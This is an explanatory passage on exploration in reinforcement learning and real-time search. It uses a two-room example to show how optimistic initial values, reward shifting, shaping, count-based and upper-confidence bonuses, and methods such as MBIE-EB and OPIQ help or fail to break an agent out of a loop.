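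*Avoiding and Escaping Depressions in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Hernández and Baier, 2012) traces an example on a grid of three rows and six columns. The goal is in the bottom right corner, and the agent starts two cells to its left, with a wall in between. The initial estimates of the distance to the goal ignore the wall, so the estimate for the agent's cell is 2, although the shortest route takes six moves. Both free neighbours have estimates of 3. The agent raises its own cell's estimate to 4 and moves away from the goal because of the tie-breaking rule. It then wanders through the eight cells to the left of the wall, visiting each two or three times, before their estimates are high enough for it to go round. It reaches the goal after 26 moves.

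A neural network's learned estimates can have depressions too. *Beyond Single-Step Updates* (2025) found large ones in networks trained to judge positions in puzzles such as Rubik's Cube. The states inside them looked almost solved but needed many more moves. Training on the results of a short search instead of a single-step lookahead made the depressions much smaller.

### Scrubbing

Game developers dislike LRTA\* because its agents walk over the same ground again and again, which looks irrational to players. Researchers call this *scrubbing*. Sturtevant and Bulitko use a strict definition, in which the number of visits grows faster than the number of cells as the map gets larger. They proved that scrubbing is unavoidable under these assumptions:

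- every move costs 1 and all estimates are whole numbers;
- the agent looks only one step ahead;
- ties between neighbours go against the agent, sending it back the way it came;
- the number of cells within a given distance grows as a power of that distance, as on a flat map;
- the error in the starting estimates grows in proportion to the size of the map.

They consider a single journey to the goal, but show that scrubbing also occurs if the agent repeats the journey until its estimates stop changing.

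The proof adds up how much the agent must increase its estimates. To leave a depression, the agent must raise its estimate for the deepest cell by some amount D. Neighbouring estimates can never differ by more than 1, so the estimates around that cell must also rise, by at least D − 2i for a cell i steps away. On a flat map, the total increase grows as D³, while the number of cells grows only as D². Each move adds at most 2 to the total, so the number of moves also grows at least as D³.

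One of their maps is a square with a corner-shaped wall between the start and the goal. If its side is n cells long and n is odd, the estimates have to rise by at least (n − 3)(n − 1)(n + 1) / 24 in total. A side of 101 therefore requires at least 20,825 moves on roughly 10,000 cells, or about two visits per cell. A side of 1,001 requires almost 21 million moves on about a million cells, or about 21 per cell.

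The assumption that ties break unfavourably is a strong one, and Sturtevant and Bulitko show that dropping it can make a big difference. In a row of ten cells with favourable ties, the agent walks straight to the goal in nine moves. They also built cases in which an agent avoids scrubbing because it looks further ahead or because moves cost 1.5 instead of 1, but small changes to these cases bring the scrubbing back.

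Their experiments suggest that the problem is common in practice. On corner maps with random tie-breaking, the agent did at least as much learning in the deepest cell as the theory predicts in 82% of trials. They also ran 600 route-finding problems on maps from the game *Dragon Age: Origins*, where several of the assumptions fail. The distance travelled still grew roughly as the largest rise in any estimate, raised to a power between 2.5 and 2.65. They fitted these curves by eye, so the exact exponents are uncertain, but both are above 2, the exponent that would match the growth of a flat map.

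### Leaving a depression sooner

An agent with a complete map and time to plan can search the map before moving. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) notes that all the leading classical planners use best-first search, which can switch to any promising state found so far. An agent that is already moving has to walk to that state before it can continue from it. *Real-Time LaCAM for Real-Time MAPF* (2025) describes a compromise called Time-Bounded A\*, in which the agent continues a single search from its starting point as it moves and walks back when another branch looks better.

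Hernández and Baier developed two methods to help agents on unknown maps leave depressions sooner. Both use the fact that a cell's estimate rises only if the cell lies in a depression. In the simpler method, every cell whose estimate has risen is marked, and the agent chooses among unmarked cells. If every available cell is marked, it uses its usual rule. In the better method, the agent picks the available cell whose estimate has risen least since the start, because cells near the border of a depression usually need less correction than those deep inside.

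They tested both methods on an improved version of LRTA\* that searches further ahead and updates many cells at once. On maps from two commercial games, the better method found routes that were shorter on average by a factor of 1.66 to about 10, with the largest gains when the agent had little time to plan. Over 60,000 runs, it found a shorter route in 69.9% of cases and a longer one in 9.2%.

The method can backfire in narrow corridors. If an agent walks down the corridor that leads out but turns back, it raises the estimates there and then explores everything else before returning. In a maze with corridors four cells wide, the improvement largely disappeared when the agent searched far ahead. Hernández and Baier also constructed maps on which the marking method performs arbitrarily worse than the original algorithm.

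## Do optimistic initial values prevent the loop?

In the two-room example so far, every entry in the table started at 0. *Optimistic initial values* are starting action values at or above the best return the agent could obtain, which in the two rooms is 10, the reward for a lucky trip through the door. The designer sets all three entries to 10 or more and changes nothing else, and the agent can be purely greedy.

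With alpha at 0.5 and gamma at 0.9, the first walk from A to B gives

10 + 0.5 [0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10] = 9.5

In B, both actions have a value of 10. Suppose the agent breaks the tie by going back:

10 + 0.5 [0 + 0.9 × 9.5 − 10] = 9.275

When the greedy agent next visits B, the door still has its starting value of 10, so the agent takes it. The value of walking drops each time the agent walks, because the actual results fall short of the starting value. An untried action keeps its starting value, so it eventually has the highest value in its state.

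Optimistic initial values also work over distance, where random moves fail. In the corridor of three risky moves, each move has a reward of −5, and the last earns an additional +100. If all values start at 100, taking the first move lowers its value only to 92.5, because the next move is untried and still has a value of 100. The agent turns back at most once from each point in the corridor before it tries the move ahead.

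### How many bad draws the door survives

A high start makes sure that the agent tries the door, but the door can still go badly. From 10, an unlucky first try gives

10 + 0.5 [−10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10] = 0

Going back still has a value near 10, so the agent returns to pacing. The walking values shrink toward 0 with every lap, but they never reach it because each update only averages positive numbers and multiplies them by 0.9. The door's value stays at 0, just below the walking values, so the agent remains as stuck as it was with a table of zeros.

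A starting value of 20 works a little better. One bad try lowers the door's value to 5, but the loop's value eventually falls below 5 and the agent tries the door again. A second bad try lowers the door's value to −2.5, and the agent never tries it again. The two bad tries don't have to be in a row. After the first, the door's value is at most 5 and can't climb back to 10, so the next bad try always starts the permanent loop. The agent takes the door ten times on average before it stops trying, compared with five times for a starting value of 0 or 10.

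Raising the door's starting value further makes the agent persist longer, but the value required more than doubles with each additional bad try. With alpha at 0.5, the agent will still choose the door after n bad tries in a row at the outset only if the starting value is above 10 × (2ⁿ − 1). That is 30 for two bad tries, 70 for three and 310 for five.

A smaller learning rate does much more:

| Starting value | Alpha | Door's value after successive bad tries | Bad tries in a row until stuck | Chance of that at the outset |
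|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | −1 | 1 | 1 in 5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 5 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 5, −2.5 | 2 | 1 in 25 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 8, 6.2, 4.58, 3.12, 1.81, 0.63, −0.43 | 7 | 1 in 78,125 |

As the first row shows, a small alpha alone isn't enough. The agent needs a high start and slow learning together.

Even then, the protection is temporary. With alpha at 0.1, the starting value has lost about nine tenths of its weight after 22 tries, and from then on only the small alpha keeps the door's value above zero. Seven bad tries in a row push any value of 10 or less below zero. An agent that keeps taking the door will have such a streak about once in 98,000 tries on average, and a shorter streak is enough when the value is low. If the agent keeps learning indefinitely, the loop therefore still forms, though usually very late.

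Shrinking learning rates, which the convergence proof for Q-learning requires, can remove the protection altogether. If the rate is 1 divided by the number of tries, the first update has a rate of 1 and erases the starting value. If that first try is unlucky, the door's value becomes −10, however high it started.

### How slowly the loop loses its appeal

Optimism also takes time to work, because the loop's values start out inflated too. If both walking values equal v, the temporal-difference error on a step is gamma × v − v, or −(1 − gamma) × v. The update multiplies this error by alpha, so with alpha at 0.5 and gamma at 0.9, the loop loses about 5% of its value per step.

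If values again start at 20 and the door's value is 5 after one bad try, the agent makes 21 round trips before the value of going back falls below 5. With gamma at 0.99, it makes 208. With gamma at 1 and no step cost, the error is zero, so the loop's value stays at 20 and the agent never returns to the door, even though the door's value is positive.

A small alpha slows this down as well. It protects the door's value best after bad tries, but it also makes the agent pace longest. With a starting value of 10, alpha at 0.1 and gamma at 0.9, the door's value drops to 8 after the first bad try, and the loop's value takes 21 round trips to fall below that. An agent that had six bad tries in a row would make about 260 round trips in all before the seventh try.

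### Why zero is optimistic when every step costs something

Optimistic initial values come with a guarantee in deterministic problems, where an action taken in a given state always has the same result. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) studied agents that have to find a goal in an unknown environment of this kind, and counted the actions an agent takes before it first reaches the goal.

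Earlier work had made Q-learning look hopeless here. If the goal gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and all values start at 0, then every update has an error of zero until the agent reaches the goal. The values stay at 0 and don't record where the agent has been, so at best it wanders at random. In a row of n states where one action moves forward and the other sends the agent back to the start, an agent choosing at random needs 2ⁿ − 2 steps on average to reach the end, which is about a million for 20 states.

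Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, describes two simple remedies. One is to give −1 for every action and nothing for reaching the goal, and to start all values at 0. The other is to keep the goal reward of 1, start all values at 1, and use discounting. For a greedy agent with a learning rate of 1, the number of steps in both cases grows at most with the cube of the number of states.

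The remedies work for the same reason: they make the initial values optimistic, here without changing the table. If every action gives a reward of −1 and the goal adds nothing, the best possible return is −1, from one step away. All true values are therefore below the initial value of 0. Each action's value drops below 0 as soon as the agent tries it, so untried actions, still at 0, have the highest values. This depends on the goal giving no reward. In the two rooms, the door is worth 6, so an initial value of 0 is still too low for it, with or without a penalty for each step of walking.

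No method that starts without a map can beat the cubic bound in the worst case. *Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) proves this with a row of states in which each state has one action leading forward and one leading back to each earlier state. An unlucky agent tries every backward action first and has to walk forward again after each. With n states this can take n³/6 − n/6 steps, or 1,330 for 20 states.

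A map can still help in other environments. They compare Q-learning with a variant that explores actions in the same order but takes the shortest known route to the next untried one. In one environment with 101 states, their formulas give at least 62,475 steps for Q-learning in the worst case and at most 3,974 for the variant. Q-learning chooses actions using only the values in its current state, so it repeatedly passes through states it has already visited.

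The guarantee doesn't cover the door, though, because the door's outcome is random. In a deterministic problem, an optimistic estimate stays optimistic because each action always has the outcome the agent observed. With random outcomes, a greedy agent can get stuck after one bad sample, which Koenig, following Leslie Kaelbling, calls *sticking*. He leaves the extension of the proof for Q-learning to future work.

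He does give the same cubic bound for a related algorithm, Q-hat-learning, even when outcomes are random. But Q-hat-learning values each action by its worst possible result, so the door is worth −10, and one bad try fixes the agent's estimate there permanently.

### Keeping a noisy estimate from falling too far

Lim and DeJong (2005), in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, asked how far below the truth an optimistic start can fall when outcomes are random. They call Q-learning *admissible* if, after every update, each value is at least the true value minus a margin ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Q-learning has this property if every starting value is at or above the true value and the constant learning rate satisfies

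alpha ≤ 2 ε² (1 − gamma)² / [Vmax² ln(2/δ)]

where Vmax is the largest size any return can have.

The proof treats each value as a weighted average of samples, with recent ones counting most. A standard inequality limits how far such an average differs from its mean by chance. A smaller alpha lowers that limit by spreading the weight over more samples. Errors in later states also pass back to earlier ones, multiplied by gamma at each step. Summing these errors multiplies the limit by 1/(1 − gamma), which gives the factor (1 − gamma)².

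When the formula is applied to the door, the margin is 6, because the door's value has to stay above 0. The inequality in the proof requires the distance between the worst and the best return, which equals Vmax only when returns can't be negative. For the door, that distance is 20. With δ at 5%, alpha must then be at most about 0.0005, which is 1/200 of the 0.1 in the table.

Most of this caution is unnecessary for the door itself. Going through it ends the episode, so its estimate doesn't depend on any other estimate, and the factor (1 − gamma)² can be dropped. The limit is then about 0.05, which is comparable to 0.1. But the 5% applies to each update separately, so the risk still adds up over a long run.

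One of their experiments, Task 2, is close to the safe loop. The agent starts in the middle of a row with a goal at each end. The better goal gives a reward of 10 and the lesser one gives 1. Only one action leads towards the better goal. It works 80% of the time and otherwise sends the agent back to the start of that side. Every other action leads towards the lesser goal and works 99% of the time.

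All rewards were positive or zero, so an initial value of 0 was pessimistic. Agents that started at 0, or at other low values, quickly settled on the lesser goal. With epsilon-greedy action selection (epsilon = 0.1) and a learning rate (alpha) of 0.05, they needed an enormous number of trials to escape it. Agents that acted entirely at random did better because they couldn't settle on the lesser goal. Agents with optimistic initial values found the better goal much sooner, and their advantage grew exponentially with the length of the row. They also learned faster with a constant learning rate than with a shrinking one.

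Optimistic initial values don't always lead to the fastest learning. In Task 1, which has only one goal, agents with low but non-zero starting values learned faster than optimistic ones, which first had to lower their inflated estimates. Lim and DeJong's result limits how far values fall below the true values but not how quickly overestimates shrink, so it doesn't prove that optimistic Q-learning is fast when outcomes are random.

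Researchers got a full guarantee by changing the algorithm so that one bad outcome can't lower an action's value by itself. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) analyses two such methods. *R-max* builds a model of the environment. It values each action at an upper bound until the agent has tried that action m times, and then uses the average results. *Delayed Q-learning* needs no model. It also waits for m tries, then replaces the old value with the average of the values those tries suggest plus a small bonus, but only if this lowers the value noticeably.

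With m at 10, the door's average is 0 or less only if at least five of the ten tries are bad, which happens to about 3.3% of agents. With m at 20, the average is 0 or less for about 0.26% of agents. R-max uses only the first m tries, so an agent whose average comes out negative never corrects it. The theory allows for some chance of failure, with m set large enough to keep that chance small.

Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of steps on which an agent acts noticeably worse than the best is at most in the order of

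- S²A / [ε³ (1 − gamma)⁶] for R-max
- SA / [ε⁴ (1 − gamma)⁸] for delayed Q-learning

with S states, A actions and ε the loss that counts as noticeable. These are polynomials, but with gamma at 0.9 the last factor alone is a million for R-max and a hundred million for delayed Q-learning. Strehl and colleagues accept that such worst-case figures can be far too gloomy for real problems.

The bound for delayed Q-learning also shrinks if the starting values exceed the true ones by less, so they should be high enough to be safe but no higher. *ReversedQ* (2026) gives a practical example based on RandomizedQ, a method that periodically resets some of its values to a high level so that old data can't keep them low. The reset level was twice the number of steps left in the episode, which is more than the total reward the environment could give. Halving it made a big difference to learning speed. Resets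 of this kind could also free an agent that is already in the loop, whereas an optimistic start has to be in place before the bad experience.

### Shifting the rewards instead of the table

A designer who can't easily change the starting values can make them more optimistic by lowering every reward by the same amount. If an agent acts forever, adding a constant b to every reward adds b / (1 − gamma) to every true value. With gamma at 0.9, subtracting 1 from each reward lowers every true value by 10, so starting values of 0 become as optimistic as starting values of 10 were before.

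Episodes that end need an extra adjustment. In the two rooms, the door stops the series of −1s, so the missing ones, worth −9 in total, must be added to its reward. Its outcomes become 10 − 1 − 9 = 0 and −10 − 1 − 9 = −20. If values start at 0 and alpha is 0.5, an unlucky try lowers the door's value to −10, while the loop's value falls towards −10 without reaching it. The agent is stuck exactly as before, with every number 10 lower.

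The step penalty described earlier freed the agent because the penalties stopped at the door, which made leaving more attractive than pacing. This changed the task, which goes beyond setting optimistic initial values.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved a more general version. *Shaping* means giving an agent extra rewards to guide it. In the potential-based form, the designer assigns each state a number Φ, its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns an extra

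gamma × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent can't gain reward overall by walking in circles to collect these extra rewards, and they leave the best behaviour unchanged. Wiewiora compared an agent that receives them with one that doesn't but starts with Φ(s) added to its action values in each state s. Given the same experience, both make the same updates. They also choose actions in the same way under any rule that depends only on differences between action values, including greedy, epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann choice.

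The two-room example confirms this. A potential of 10 in both rooms and 0 after the door adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 to the reward for each walk and −10 to the reward for the door, the same numbers as above. So potential-based shaping can't give a table-based agent any exploration that different initial values in the table wouldn't. Wiewiora warns that a badly chosen potential acts like a pessimistic start and can make exploration times exponential again.

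Later work also finds that the starting values and the potential have to match. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites evidence that, for epsilon-greedy agents, learning speed depends on how optimistic the starting values are compared with the potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a case where optimism slows learning. On a 25 × 25 grid, with the true values as the potential, the best actions have a shaped value of 0 and all others have negative values. Learning should be fastest when the starting values are just below 0, because the value of the first good action the agent finds immediately rises above the rest, but this requires a potential that already contains the solution.

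### Why neural networks lose their optimism

A neural network, unlike a table, computes all its values from shared weights, so an update for walking can change the door's value too. Optimism works only if untried actions keep their high values while the values of tried actions fall, and a network doesn't guarantee that.

Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, demonstrated this on a simple curve-fitting problem with one input. They set a constant in the final layer of ten networks so that the outputs started around 3, then trained the networks on a handful of data points. Away from those points, the outputs moved away from 3 and differed widely between networks, although the training data was the same. For an agent, this means that a door it has never opened can look good or bad depending on the network's random starting weights.

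Common ways of initializing a network make the problem worse because they produce starting values around 0, the lowest possible value when no reward is negative.

Shifting the rewards had looked promising before that. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling, 2014) describes a method that doesn't require knowing the size of the rewards in advance. It divides each reward by the size of the first non-zero reward, then subtracts 1 − gamma. Starting the values at 0 then corresponds to expecting one reward as large as the first non-zero one. Because the shift makes short episodes attractive, the method also adds a negative reward at the end of each episode to stand in for the steps that didn't take place. In the two rooms, the first non-zero reward has size 10 whether the door goes well or badly, so the method is equivalent to starting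 the values at 10, which fails after one bad draw when alpha is 0.5.

They tested it on two Atari games, using Sarsa with a weighted sum of 28,672 screen features, which is simpler than a deep network. In *Freeway*, a chicken has to cross a busy road to score, and the shifted agents learned faster. In *Private Eye*, the player has to travel a long way past enemies that cost points. The optimistic agents took much longer to give up on bad states in this game, but with a high learning rate they also found rewards on a scale that ordinary Sarsa never reached.

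Rashid and colleagues tried both tricks with deep Q-networks. They first used a chain of 100 states with a small reward at the near end and a large one at the far end. Raising the constant in the final layer helped a good deal. Subtracting a constant from the rewards failed in every configuration, and the agents settled for the small reward, like the pessimistic agents in Task 2. In a maze that the agent saw as an image, neither trick had much effect. Only their own method, OPIQ, which adds a bonus based on visit counts outside the network, found the goal.

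Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) came to a more favourable conclusion in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. They argue that the equivalence between shifted rewards and starting values also holds for networks whose values start near 0. A deep Q-network with 0.5 subtracted from every reward explored better than an ordinary one on a set of five tasks, one with a car that has to climb a hill and four with grid mazes. Adding a positive constant instead made agents cautious, which helped when they had to learn from a fixed set of recorded data and couldn't test their guesses.

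The two sets of results conflict, and neither paper resolves this. One possible reason is that networks generalise differently from task to task. Another is that subtracting a constant also penalises every step, so in a maze where the episode ends at the goal, the agent actually does better by leaving sooner. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for choosing the constant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which trains an agent to tune an optimisation program while it runs, uses a shift that adapts to the problem instead of a fixed one.

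### Optimism that survives training

More recent methods keep the source of optimism separate from the network that learns the values. In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) aim for what they call *first-visit optimism*, where an action looks attractive before the agent has tried it. A bonus added to the reward can't do this directly, because the agent receives it only after taking the action.

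The method starts with several networks with random, fixed weights. For each of these, a second network learns to reproduce its outputs by ordinary temporal-difference updates. The updates use an artificial reward, f(s,a) − gamma × f(s′,a′), where f is the fixed network, which makes f exactly the correct value function for that reward. The copies are accurate where the agent has plenty of experience and inaccurate elsewhere. To choose an action, the agent adds to each action's value the largest error that any copy makes for that action.

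Wahab and colleagues show that, with enough copies and a large enough scale, the starting values are optimistic with high probability. The bonus can shrink to zero as the copies improve, although this isn't certain for neural networks. On several standard exploration problems, the method did better than two reward-bonus methods and Bootstrap DQN, which follows one of several differently initialised value networks at a time. An agent using the method should also keep trying the door for longer than one using a table with alpha at 0.5, because the copies learn gradually and a single bad try would remove only part of the door's bonus.

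Optimistic initial values can also be random. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) gives an agent a range of possible value functions, some of them high, and lets it act on one drawn at random. The designer needs to know only the largest possible reward, not the layout or the goal's location. With that knowledge, the agent solved exploration problems up to 50 steps long. Setting optimistic values in a table requires the same knowledge, but here the optimism comes from the spread of the random draws, which is wide where the agent has little data.

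## Do bonuses for rarely tried actions break the loop?

Optimistic initial values wear off partly because the table doesn't record how often the agent has tried each action. After a single bad try, the door's −5 looks as reliable as a value based on a thousand tries. A *count-based bonus* supplies the missing information. The agent keeps a count N for every pair of state and action, and each action gets a bonus of

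β / √N

where β (beta) is a constant that the designer chooses. The bonus is β after one try, half of β after four and a tenth of β after a hundred. The square root comes from statistics. The typical error of an average over N independent results shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus follows the agent's remaining uncertainty.

The agent can add the bonus to the action values when it chooses an action, without changing the learned values. Or it can receive the bonus as extra reward, so that Q-learning builds it into the values. In the two rooms, the two uses give very different results.

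The agent is again purely greedy, with alpha at 0.5, gamma at 0.9 and a table that starts at zero, and its first try of the door is again unlucky. Because β/√0 is undefined, the agent tries every action in a room once before it compares them.

### Adding the bonus at the moment of choice

With β at 10, the door is worth −5 + 10 = 5, and this doesn't change while the agent stays away. Going back has a learned value of 0 and a bonus that shrinks with each return: 10, 7.1, 5.8, 5, 4.5. The two actions are tied after four returns, and the agent retries the door after five.

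With β at 5, the door's value plus its bonus is exactly 0. Going back always has some bonus left, so the agent never retries the door. With β at 6, it retries after going back 37 times. The bonus for the loop shrinks toward 0 in the long run, so the agent eventually retries the door only if the door's own bonus outweighs its negative value. A designer who doesn't know how large the penalties are can't tell whether the bonus will be large enough.

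A second bad result lowers the door's value to −7.5 and its bonus to 7.1. The total is now −0.4, and the agent with β at 10 is stuck for good. To keep trying after n bad results in a row at the outset, it needs

β > 10 √n (1 − 1/2ⁿ)

That is 10.6 for two bad results, 15.2 for three and 21.7 for five. An optimistic starting value would have to be above 310 to stay above zero after five, so the bonus gives the same protection with a much smaller number. The protection is still temporary if alpha stays at 0.5. After 10,000 tries the door's bonus is only 0.1, and one bad result can then take even a value of 8.75 below zero.

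### Paying the bonus as a reward

If the agent receives the bonus as reward, the unlucky first try gives the door a value of

0 + 0.5 [−10 + β + 0 − 0] = β/2 − 5

For any β up to 10, this is zero or less. Walking between the rooms now earns a small positive reward at every step, so the loop's values stay above zero forever. Q-learning doesn't update the door's value while the agent avoids the door, so the agent stays in the loop.

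With β at 12 the door's value is 1, but the loop has become attractive too. An agent that paces collects a bonus at every step, and with gamma at 0.9 these add up to about ten times the current bonus. The learned value of going back climbs to almost 29 before it starts to fall, roughly as 120/√n after n round trips. It drops below 1 after about 14,400 round trips. A larger β helps only up to a point. The number of round trips is about

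(20β / (β − 10))²

which never falls below 400, because the door received half of one bonus while the loop's values contain about ten. If the designer introduces the bonus only after the bad result, the door's value stays at −5 and no β is large enough.

| Use of the bonus | Setting | When the agent retries the door |
|---|---|---|
| Added at choice | β = 5 | never |
| Added at choice | β = 6 | after going back 37 times |
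| Added at choice | β = 10 | after going back 5 times |
| Paid as reward | β = 10 | never |
| Paid as reward | β = 12 | after about 14,400 round trips |
| Paid as reward | β = 20 | after about 1,600 round trips |

Wahab and colleagues compared two ways of using exploration bonuses on Deepsea, a grid in which random moves rarely reach the far corner. They removed the grid's own rewards. On a grid with 1,275 reachable states, every method quickly found about 300. Two methods that treat bonuses as rewards, and base them on prediction errors instead of counts, then found few or no new states. The method that adds its bonus when choosing an action went on to visit all 1,275.

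The difference was smaller on Puddle World, where the agent has to get past heavily penalised puddles to reach a goal. Adding the bonus when the agent chooses an action still worked best, but both methods that add it to the reward were competitive. On six Atari games, the better of those two did about as well overall as adding the bonus when choosing an action. So a reward bonus doesn't always make an agent with a neural network fail, although the two-room arithmetic shows how it can.

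### A bonus that grows while the agent stays away

A fixed β fails when it is too small. An *upper-confidence bonus* avoids this by growing slowly for as long as the agent ignores an action. Its usual form is

c √(ln t / N)

where t is the number of choices the agent has made in that state, N is the number of times it picked this action, and c is a constant. The agent adds the bonus at choice. The logarithm of t has no upper limit, so an avoided action always wins in the end.

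The wait can be very long, however. The door has N = 1 and a value of −5, so its bonus must exceed 5 plus the bonus left for going back. This takes about ten visits to B at c = 5, about 820 at c = 2, and about 7 × 10¹⁰ at c = 1, where ln t has to reach 25.

A second bad result delays the next retry much further, because it lowers the value to −7.5 and divides the bonus by √2. With c at 2, the agent next retries after about 1.6 × 10¹² visits. The guarantee that it will retry is therefore of little practical use unless c suits the size of the rewards. The standard choice for rewards between 0 and 1 is √2. The door's results differ by 20, so the matching c is 20√2, or about 28. With that c, the agent retries within a few visits.

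This persistence is a drawback if the door really is bad. If the door always gave −10, an agent with c = 28 would still take it a little over a hundred times in its first million visits to B.

### Bonuses with a guarantee

Two algorithms show how large a bonus must be for a proof to go through. The first is MBIE-EB, short for model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus, which Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, introduced and analysed. The agent records the average reward R̂ of each action and how often the action led to each next state, T̂. It then solves this set of equations for all its values at once:

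Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + gamma Σ T̂(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,·) + β / √N(s,a)

MBIE-EB adds the bonus to the reward, but it can update an action's value without the agent taking that action. The door keeps its full bonus however long the agent stays away, and each change in value spreads immediately to every other room.

The proof needs β to be

[1 / (1 − gamma)] √( ln(2SAm/δ) / 2 )

for rewards between 0 and 1, with S states and A actions. Here m is the number of tries per action that the model uses, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. With m at a million and δ at 5%, this gives about 31. In the two rooms, only the door's result is random. It can vary by 20 and ends the episode, so the same statistical argument requires a β of about 61.

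One bad result gives the door an average reward of −10, and the bonus lifts its value to about 51. The loop's value is again about ten times its current bonus, so the agent isn't stuck and tries the door again after about 140 round trips, though this is slow for such a small environment.

Apart from logarithmic factors, MBIE-EB has the same bound on the number of poor steps as R-max, the model-based method that assumes the best about an action until it has tried it m times. Strehl and Littman argue informally that MBIE-EB should need less experience in practice because it can drop a clearly inferior action early. In their experiments, the related algorithm MBIE did best when m was very large or infinite.

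Solving a full model after every step is practical only in small environments. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, achieved a similar guarantee with ordinary Q-learning updates. Their episodes last exactly H steps, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and all values start at H, the highest possible return. The table has separate entries for each step of the episode. On the t-th try of an action, the update is

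Q(s,a) becomes (1 − αₜ) Q(s,a) + αₜ [ r + V(s′) + bₜ ]

with αₜ = (H + 1) / (H + t) and bₜ = c √(H³ ι / t)

V(s′) is the highest action value in the next state, capped at H, and ι is a logarithm that grows slowly with the size of the problem and the total number of steps. The first learning rate is 1, so trying an action once completely replaces its optimistic starting value, and all optimism after that must come from the bonus.

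This bonus is added to the reward, as in the version that did so badly in the two rooms, but it works here because it is very large. With H = 10, ι = 10 and c = 2 (a value of c that Rashid and colleagues found large enough for the proof), the first bonus is 200, twenty times the best possible return. The bonuses alone keep an action's value at 10 or more for its first 400 tries, however badly those tries go.

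The result concerns *regret*, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that acts optimally from the start. After T steps, with high probability, the regret is at most in the order of

√(H⁴ S A T ι)

The total loss grows with the square root of T, so the average loss per step falls towards zero. A more refined bonus that accounts for how much results have varied replaces H⁴ with H³ when T is large. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order of √(H² S A T). By contrast, epsilon-greedy Q-learning that starts at zero can need on the order of A to the power H/2 steps, which is about 10¹² for four actions and 40 steps per episode.

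The unusual learning rate matters as much as the bonus. A rate of 1/t weights all results equally, including early ones based on poor estimates of later states. The rate used here gives recent results more weight. Without it, the known guarantees required a number of samples that grew exponentially with H.

### Counting what an agent has never seen twice

All these methods need a count for each state. An agent that plays a video game from screen images almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would be zero. Two approaches to this problem from 2016 are now mainly of historical interest, but later methods still build on them.

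Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. They trained a density model, a program that estimates how probable each image is given the images so far. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. The pseudo-count is

N̂ = ρ (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

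A familiar image barely changes the model, so the denominator is small and the count is large. For a model that only records frequencies, the formula returns the true count. For example, an image that appeared twice in the first 100 has ρ = 2/100 and ρ′ = 3/101, which gives a count of 2. With a model that generalises, similar images also raise the count.

The agents received an extra reward of β / √(N̂ + 0.01), with β set to 0.05. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare and most earlier agents scored close to zero, the agent with this bonus learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames. An agent that used shifted rewards to imitate optimistic initial values did better than the ordinary agent in *Freeway*, but not in the other four games tested.

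The same paper explains why the bonus should shrink as 1/√N and not faster. Kolter and Ng had shown that an algorithm whose bonus is at most β/N explores too little to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. A bonus of 0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01) can never exceed 0.5. In the two rooms, where a reward bonus needs a β above 10, it would leave the agent stuck. A bonus that helps an agent find distant rewards may be far too small to overcome a penalty.

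*Hashing* is a simpler way to count. In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) multiplied each state's features by a random matrix and kept only the signs of the results. Similar states tend to get the same short code of plus and minus ones. The agent counts how many times it has seen each code, N, and receives β/√N as extra reward. Longer codes distinguish more states but generalise less between them.

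On several robot-control tasks with rare rewards, the agents with hashing reached the goal, while those that explored with random noise failed completely. The Atari results were mixed. The best of three ways of preparing the images raised the average score from 121 to 616 in *Venture* and from 2,869 to 5,214 in *Frostbite*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the three versions averaged 0, 75 and 238, compared with 3,439 for pseudo-counts.

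Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent must reach a new state by some other means before it can receive the bonus. They counted visits to states rather than tries of each action in a state, and found that counting actions brought no significant improvement. They suggest that their agents behaved randomly enough to try most actions anyway. A greedy agent in the safe loop doesn't try most actions, and in room B a bonus based on state visits would be the same whether it went back or took the door.

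Later work tried to improve the counting. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) examined how far a better density model improves exploration. *VDSC* (2024), which also counts by hashing, warns that adding bonuses to rewards can distort the environment's feedback and worsen behaviour. It describes the right scale for the bonus as unresolved in deep reinforcement learning.

### OPIQ: a bonus outside the network

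Rashid and colleagues designed OPIQ, short for Optimistic Pessimistically Initialised Q-Learning, for networks, which don't keep their high starting values for untried actions. OPIQ leaves the network's values as they are and adds a separate term:

Q⁺(s,a) = Q(s,a) + C / (N(s,a) + 1)ᴹ

C sets the size of the bonus, and M sets how quickly it fades. An untried action gets the full bonus C, so the formula needs no special rule for N = 0.

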